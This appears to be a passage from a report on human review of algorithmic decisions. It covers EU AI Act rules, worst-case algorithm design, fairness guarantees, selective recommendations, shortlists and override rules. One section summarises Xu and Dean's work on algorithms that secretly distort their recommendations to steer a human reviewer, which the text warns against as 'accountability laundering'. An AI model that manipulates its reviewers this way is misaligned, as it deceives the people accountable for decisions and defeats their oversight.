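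A second reviewer can help too, particularly if neither knows what the other decided. Suppose each reviewer working independently catches 40 percent of errors, and one objection is enough to stop a decision. Together they catch 64 percent. But if the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved the case and catches only 10 percent of the remaining errors, the total falls to 46 percent. The AI Act requires two qualified people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It allows some exceptions for police and border authorities.

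The hardest condition to write into law is that reviewers have fitting intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated demands for welfare repayments, but their performance targets rewarded them for issuing more notices. The European recruiters and bank staff put their employers' interests ahead of fairness even without such targets.

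Laws on human review in effect require a reviewer to protect the public from the designer's system, even though the designer chooses, pays and manages that reviewer. Time, training and authority can help the reviewer achieve the law's purpose if the designer shares it, but otherwise a capable and loyal reviewer may only help the system reach the wrong goal. The EDPS therefore calls for an outright ban on systems that violate the law or people's fundamental rights, even if someone reviews their decisions. More generally, much like Green, it recommends that organisations supplement human review with checks such as public evaluation and approval before they use a system.

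## Choosing the algorithm and the override rules together

An agency that wants to test its software and reviewers together first has to decide which combination to test. If it chooses the algorithm first and writes the rules for reviewers later, it may miss the best combination, because the best algorithm depends on which recommendations reviewers may change and how they will respond, and the best rules depend on which mistakes the algorithm makes.

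### Planning for the worst reviewers

A cautious agency could assume the worst about its advisers. For each algorithm, it would work out the lowest score that advisers could produce within the rules, then pick the algorithm whose lowest score is highest. Tschiatschek and colleagues write this as

choose *A* to maximise the minimum of *F*(*π*) over all *π* in Π(*A*),

where Π(*A*) contains every way of deciding that is open to the advisers when the agency uses algorithm *A*.

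Suppose an agency is comparing three algorithms on 1,000 jobseekers. Each algorithm refers its doubtful cases to advisers, who can't override it on the others. Typical advisers get 75 percent of the referred cases right, and the worst possible advisers get them all wrong.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 820 | 800 | 810 |
| Cases referred to advisers | 100 | 200 | 20 |
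| Referred cases already right | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Right after typical review | 835 | 850 | 815 |
| Right after the worst review | 760 | 700 | 800 |

Algorithm 1 is the most accurate by itself, and Algorithm 2 is best with typical advisers. A designer following the worst-case rule picks Algorithm 3 because advisers can do so little to worsen its results. If the advisers turn out to be typical, Algorithm 3 leads to 35 fewer right decisions than Algorithm 2.

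The agency may not need to be so pessimistic, because even a rough test of the advisers could show which algorithm to choose. Algorithm 3 is best only if advisers get fewer than half of the referred cases right. Algorithm 1 is best if they get between 50 and 60 percent right, and Algorithm 2 is best if they get more than 60 percent right.

The worst-case rule matters because the number of cases advisers can review depends on the algorithm. If advisers could change any 50 recommendations under every algorithm, the worst advisers would always turn 50 right decisions into wrong ones, and an agency that cared only about accuracy would pick the most accurate algorithm.

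Advisers can also undermine a plan unintentionally. London Business School's *The best decisions are not the best advice* models decisions made in several stages. In that model, an algorithm that ignores partial compliance can produce worse results than no algorithm, even if people seldom depart from its recommendations. For example, a basic course followed by an advanced one might raise a jobseeker's chance of work by 30 percentage points, while the basic course alone lowers it by 10 because it takes up time. A single ordinary course raises the chance by 15. An algorithm that assumes full compliance will recommend the basic course first. If advisers book the advanced course only half the time, the average gain is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 points, which is less than the 15 from the ordinary course.

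### Recommendations that can't widen a gap

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply worst-case reasoning to fairness. They look for algorithms that can't make a reviewer's decisions less fair than they would be without one, whichever recommendations the reviewer follows. Their main measure of fairness is whether people who deserve a favourable decision get one at the same rate in both groups.

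Suppose that, among defendants who would not reoffend, a judge deciding alone would give a shorter sentence to 50 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants. One algorithm recommends a shorter sentence for 60 percent of each group, and another for 40 percent. Both algorithms are perfectly fair by themselves.

| Judge follows the algorithm for | Algorithm recommending 60% | Algorithm recommending 40% |
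|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% white, 30% Black | 50% white, 30% Black |
| White defendants only | 60% white, 30% Black | 40% white, 30% Black |
| Black defendants only | 50% white, 60% Black | 50% white, 40% Black |
| Everyone | 60% white, 60% Black | 40% white, 40% Black |

The gap can grow from 20 points to 30 with the first algorithm, but it can never exceed the original 20 with the second. Ge and colleagues prove that an algorithm guarantees this only if it is at least as generous as the judge to every type of defendant in the disadvantaged group and no more generous than the judge to any type in the favoured group. The algorithm's own gap must also be no larger than the judge's.

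The drawback of the guarantee is that the second algorithm recommends less leniency for white defendants than the judge would have shown, while the first never leaves either group worse off. A legislature that mainly wanted fewer people in prison could reasonably prefer the first and accept the risk of a wider gap between the groups. If the judge already treats the groups equally, the only algorithm with the guarantee is one that repeats the judge's decisions, so it offers no improvement.

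Ge and colleagues also prove that in some settings no algorithm can at once have the guarantee, be fair on its own, and be at least as accurate as the judge. In those settings, a designer might do best with an algorithm that is somewhat unfair on its own. In the example, an algorithm that recommends leniency for 48 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of Black defendants would still be safe.

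They tested the idea in a simulation of 170 Virginia judges, using sentencing records from before and after the state introduced its risk score. With the most accurate algorithm, 54 percent of judges became less fair. With the best algorithm that was fair on its own, fairness and accuracy improved on average, but 14 percent of judges became less fair and 27 percent became less accurate. With the guaranteed kind, only 2 of the 170 judges became less fair, by a negligible amount.

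The simulation assumed that judges would follow a new algorithm in the same pattern as they followed the old score. The guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, but it requires a good estimate of how each judge decides alone. If the estimates are off by up to 2 percentage points, the gap could exceed the judge's own by up to 8 points. The team also built a separate algorithm for each judge, so similar defendants before different judges could get different recommendations, which a court might find hard to defend.

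### Recommending only where it changes things for the better

A designer who knows how reviewers respond doesn't have to prepare for every possible response. McLaughlin and Spiess model an algorithm that can recommend yes, recommend no or stay silent. They assume that a recommendation never moves a decision in the opposite direction. For example, advice to hire an applicant can turn a manager's rejection into a hire, but not a hire into a rejection. The manager's response to an applicant then depends only on what the manager would do without a recommendation and whether the manager would follow one.

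A recommendation to hire matters only for applicants whom the manager would otherwise reject and will now hire. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants with similar files are good. The manager already hires 65 of them, including 60 of the good ones. If the algorithm recommends hiring all 100 and the manager complies, the firm gains 10 good workers and 25 bad ones. The recommendation is right for 70 percent of the applicants, but the firm would do better if the algorithm made no recommendation.

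McLaughlin and Spiess tested this kind of design in an online experiment with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants and could earn a bonus for correct ones. Participants knew each applicant's role, while the algorithm used only personality type. Participants could see from a chart that every engineering applicant was good, but sales and communications applicants were harder to judge.

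| Recommendations | Right decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate by themselves | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Most accurate, but silent in some cases | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Designed for the applicants people find hard | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Designed for hard applicants, and silent in some cases | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The recommendations that worked best with participants differed from the most accurate ones for only one personality type. Three of the five applicants of this type were good, so an algorithm acting alone should hire them all. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants knew to hire anyway, and most of the others were bad. The best recommendations were therefore to reject this type, relying on participants to override them for the engineers. If a firm had applied these recommendations automatically, they would have been right for 18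 of the 25 applicants, one fewer than the most accurate ones. When participants made the final decisions, these recommendations led to better results than the most accurate ones, but also to more overrides.

The experiment shows that such a design can work when people understand it. Participants could read exactly how their algorithm made its recommendations, but 376 of the 961 who had an algorithm got at least one question about it wrong. Among those 376, the differences between designs were mostly not significant. The bonus also gave every participant the same goal as the designer, so the experiment did not test whether the approach works when their goals differ.

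The researchers also knew which applicants were good, while a real firm would have to learn where its managers go wrong. Selective labels make this hard, because the firm sees only how the applicants it hires perform. McLaughlin and Spiess propose recording what people decide without help, identifying the types of cases where reversing those decisions would improve the average result, and recommending the opposite decision only in those cases. This approach gives the best worst-case result if people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right.

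A firm could instead try several sets of recommendations at random and keep the recommendation that worked best for each kind of case. In the experiment, this method selects the set that scored 78.8 percent, although another set scored 81.6 percent. The method assumes that people's response to a recommendation doesn't depend on what the algorithm recommends in other cases, and the result suggests that it does. A firm should therefore test the complete set before adopting it.

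Withholding the algorithm's recommendation may also help because people often average it with their own prediction. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* examines their tendency to use the same weights whether or not they know something useful. Suppose an adviser thinks a client needs 12 weeks of training and the algorithm recommends 6. An adviser who always weights the two equally will book 9 weeks, both when a fact from the interview justifies all 12 and when the adviser is guessing. If advisers usually know better than the algorithm in some kind of case, the agency could withhold the recommendation there.

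### Steering a biased reviewer

Xu and Dean consider a more forceful approach, in which the algorithm distorts its recommendations to get the decisions the designer wants. In one example, a loan manager underweights high probabilities, so the algorithm reports an 80 percent chance of repayment as 94 percent to get the manager to treat it as 80. In another, a bail judge is more lenient to women than to men. If a man and a woman should both get a decision of 0.4, on a scale where higher is more lenient, the algorithm would recommend 0.64 for him and 0.27 for her.

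The designer could learn from the reviewer's past decisions how to steer the reviewer with recommendations, even if every earlier recommendation was honest. It helps if the reviewer has seen different recommendations for people the reviewer could not tell apart. But no recommendation can steer a reviewer who refuses to go as far as the designer wants.

Xu and Dean also assume that the reviewer has no private information. If the reviewer does have some, steering could do real damage. An algorithm that had learned to offset an adviser's generosity would also offset the extra weeks the adviser added because of a half-finished qualification.

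The approach also depends on the reviewer not noticing the adjustment. A manager who learns that 94 means 80 can correct for it and go back to deciding as before. Xu and Dean show that once both sides anticipate each other, the recommendation can reveal only a range that contains the true value. Suppose repayment chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, losses grow with the square of the error, and the manager wants to treat everyone as 10 points safer than the firm does. In this standard version of the model, the algorithm can credibly report only whether an applicant's chance is above or below 70 percent. If the manager and the firm differ by 25 points or more, it can't credibly report anything.

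Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", where the designer secretly controls the decisions while the reviewer still appears to make them and takes the blame. The reviewer would be in a worse position than the people in Elish's crumple zones, because the designer would be using the software to mislead them. Accountability laundering would also defeat the purpose of laws that require a reviewer who can understand the output and disagree with it. McLaughlin and Spiess's designs also influence people, but the designer can explain them openly, and they work best on people who understand the explanation.

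An agency that doesn't fully trust its reviewers could also highlight particular facts in a file without recommending anything. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that this may give reasonable results even when the agency and its reviewers have somewhat different preferences, because the algorithm reveals facts and does not manipulate them. The paper leaves a full analysis of that case to future work.

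### Help from an algorithm with different preferences

In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that narrow many options down to a shortlist, from which a person chooses. They prove that an algorithm that ranks the options differently from the person can benefit that person more than one that shares the person's ranking.

In their example, Alice has three possible routes, and only the best one is useful to her. Without help, she confuses it with the second-best route 10 percent of the time. An algorithm with her exact preferences would shortlist those two routes, and she would still be wrong 10 percent of the time. An algorithm that prefers the third route to the second would shortlist the first and third, which she never confuses, so she would always choose correctly.

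When only the best option has any value, the ideal algorithm puts it first and ranks the others from worst to best. The person then has to tell the best option apart from the ones easiest to reject. The worst algorithm ranks the best option last.

Disagreement about the other options helps only if the algorithm and the person agree on which option is best, and if mistakes within the shortlist don't lose too much value. Suppose Alice's second-best route is worth 95 percent as much as the best, and the third is worth nothing. If she chooses between the best two and picks the wrong one 10 percent of the time, she averages 99.5 percent of the best route's value. With the supposedly better shortlist of the best and third routes, she would average only 98 percent even if she picked the wrong one just 2 percent of the time. Song and colleagues find that disagreement about the person's top few options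 tends to hurt, especially if the person makes many mistakes.

One algorithm also has to serve people who want different things. If 99 percent of users want one thing and 1 percent want another, the shortlist with the highest total benefit can leave the minority worse off than they would be without the algorithm. Adding some randomness to the shortlist can sometimes make every group better off, because people who want an unusual option will pick it when it appears and others will mostly ignore it. But if people's favourites are too varied to fit on a shortlist, no algorithm can help everyone.

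In this model, the person's own preferences define success. The model applies to a reviewer who shares the designer's goal but has trouble telling good options apart. For a reviewer with a value gap, a better shortlist might only make it easier to choose what the designer doesn't want. Shortlists also restrict reviewers more than recommendations do, since an adviser can't book a course that isn't on the list.

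### Limits, reasons, second opinions and earned discretion

Even with better recommendations, reviewers may still have different values from the designer, misuse information or respond badly to the recommendation. Rules about reviewers' authority to override can reduce some of the resulting harm, but each rule also blocks or discourages some good overrides.

An override limit caps the harm from different values and misused information, but it restricts the number of overrides, not their quality. An adviser who wants to help favourite clients can use every permitted override on them and have none left for someone with a job offer. The right limit also depends on the algorithm. In the example with three algorithms, a limit of 10 overrides would raise the worst result with Algorithm 1 to 810 correct cases, so a designer using the worst-case rule would choose Algorithm 1 over Algorithm 3. With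 Algorithm 2, the same limit would reduce the maximum number of cases advisers could get right from 850 to 810. In the hiring experiment, a limit of 20 percent would have interfered with the best recommendations, which relied on people to override about a quarter of them.

A separate limit for each group would protect small groups better. In the earlier example, where advisers could cancel all 25 courses for a minority of 50 people, a limit of 5 percent within the minority would allow them to cancel only two. But an adviser who sees few people from that group might not be allowed a single override for them, however good the reason.

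Requiring people to give reasons for overrides mainly addresses differences in values, because the reasons help managers tell an override based on a job offer from one based on a moral objection. The reasons can also expose weak evidence. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes the legal duty to explain government decisions as partly a remedy for officials who don't serve the people they act for. It adds that designers have incentives to choose cheap or convenient measures even when this harms other people, which is a good argument for requiring designers to give reasons too.

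Reasons take time to write, and reviewers can invent them. If only overrides need a reason, accepting a bad recommendation also becomes easier than overriding it, which can worsen automation bias. An agency could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances. It could also ask a question whose answer a manager can check, such as whether the client has a written job offer. *Adversarial Elicitation* gives some theoretical support for simple questions. In its model, a decision maker who fears that an informed party will work against her does best to ask for a yes-or-no answer, however much that party knows.

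A second review can stop overrides that come from different values or misused information, if the reviewer can see what the adviser saw. Suppose advisers make 100 overrides, of which 60 help and 40 each do the same amount of harm, for a net gain of 20. A colleague who can call the employer might approve 90 percent of the good overrides and 30 percent of the bad ones, leaving 54 good and 12 bad, a net gain of 42. A manager who sees only the file can't tell them apart and might approve 60 percent of each, leaving 36 good and 24 bad. The net gain is then 12, which is worse than having no second review, even before counting staff time and delays to clients.

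Giving reviewers with a good record wider discretion is the rule best suited to cases where reviewers misuse information, because it keeps the overrides of people who choose well. It can also work when reviewers' values differ from the agency's, if the agency judges their records by its own goals. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, differences between judges persisted over time, which supports the rule. But it would be hard to apply, because the average judge had only about 500 released defendants. With misconduct around 15 percent, the standard error of a judge's misconduct rate would be about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the 1.5 points by which the better judges beat the algorithm. A judge would need more than 2,200 released defendants for an advantage of that size to be twice the standard error.

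An agency that graded its advisers on so little evidence would often reward luck. Advisers might also avoid difficult cases to protect their records, and clients would get different treatment depending on how much freedom their adviser had to override. Grading kinds of cases is easier than grading advisers. If advisers as a group have done well when they override for clients with job offers, the agency could give all of them more freedom in those cases. This needs far less evidence about each adviser, but it gives the best advisers no more freedom than the rest.

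If an agency applies these rules only to overrides, they won't catch a bad recommendation that a reviewer accepts. To address those errors, the agency needs to improve the recommendations, withhold them where reviewers usually know more than the algorithm, or check accepted cases.

### What reviewers and designers need to know

Many explanation tools show which facts raised or lowered a prediction. An Austrian adviser could learn from one that a woman's care duties and interrupted work history lowered her score. The adviser still wouldn't know whether the agency wanted to spend more on people with care duties, or how many women were already getting courses elsewhere. The managers who chose the algorithm wouldn't learn how the adviser was likely to use the score. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should also cover the reviewer's role and the expected effects on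 society.

Tschiatschek's team suggest spelling out the goals for reviewers by interviewing the people in charge, turning their answers into a draft objective, and revising it until it reflects what those people want. They also suggest showing reviewers example cases where the designer would expect an override. This would help reviewers who misunderstand the goals, but those who disagree with the goals may carry on as before, or may know better which decisions to change.

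Current totals for the whole agency would show the North and South offices the gap between men and women that neither could see in its own files. But totals without instructions could lead to overcorrection. If ten offices learn that the agency has supported 20 too few women, and each tries to make up the whole difference, they will add 200 women instead of 20. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend also giving advisers suggestions on how to use the totals. In this example, that could mean asking each office to support two more women.

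Designers need to know what reviewers do with the recommendations and why. If advisers change many decisions, Tschiatschek's team suggest interviewing them and comparing their aims with the agency's. They also suggest showing designers forecasts under different assumptions about reviewers, such as how employment in each age group would change if advisers favoured older clients. Designers could then compare algorithms by their likely results in practice.

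Override records alone aren't enough for such forecasts, because they don't show what advisers would have done without a recommendation. Ge's and McLaughlin's methods both require that information. An agency could collect it before introducing the algorithm, or later by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. The sample would also show whether advisers could still decide without help.
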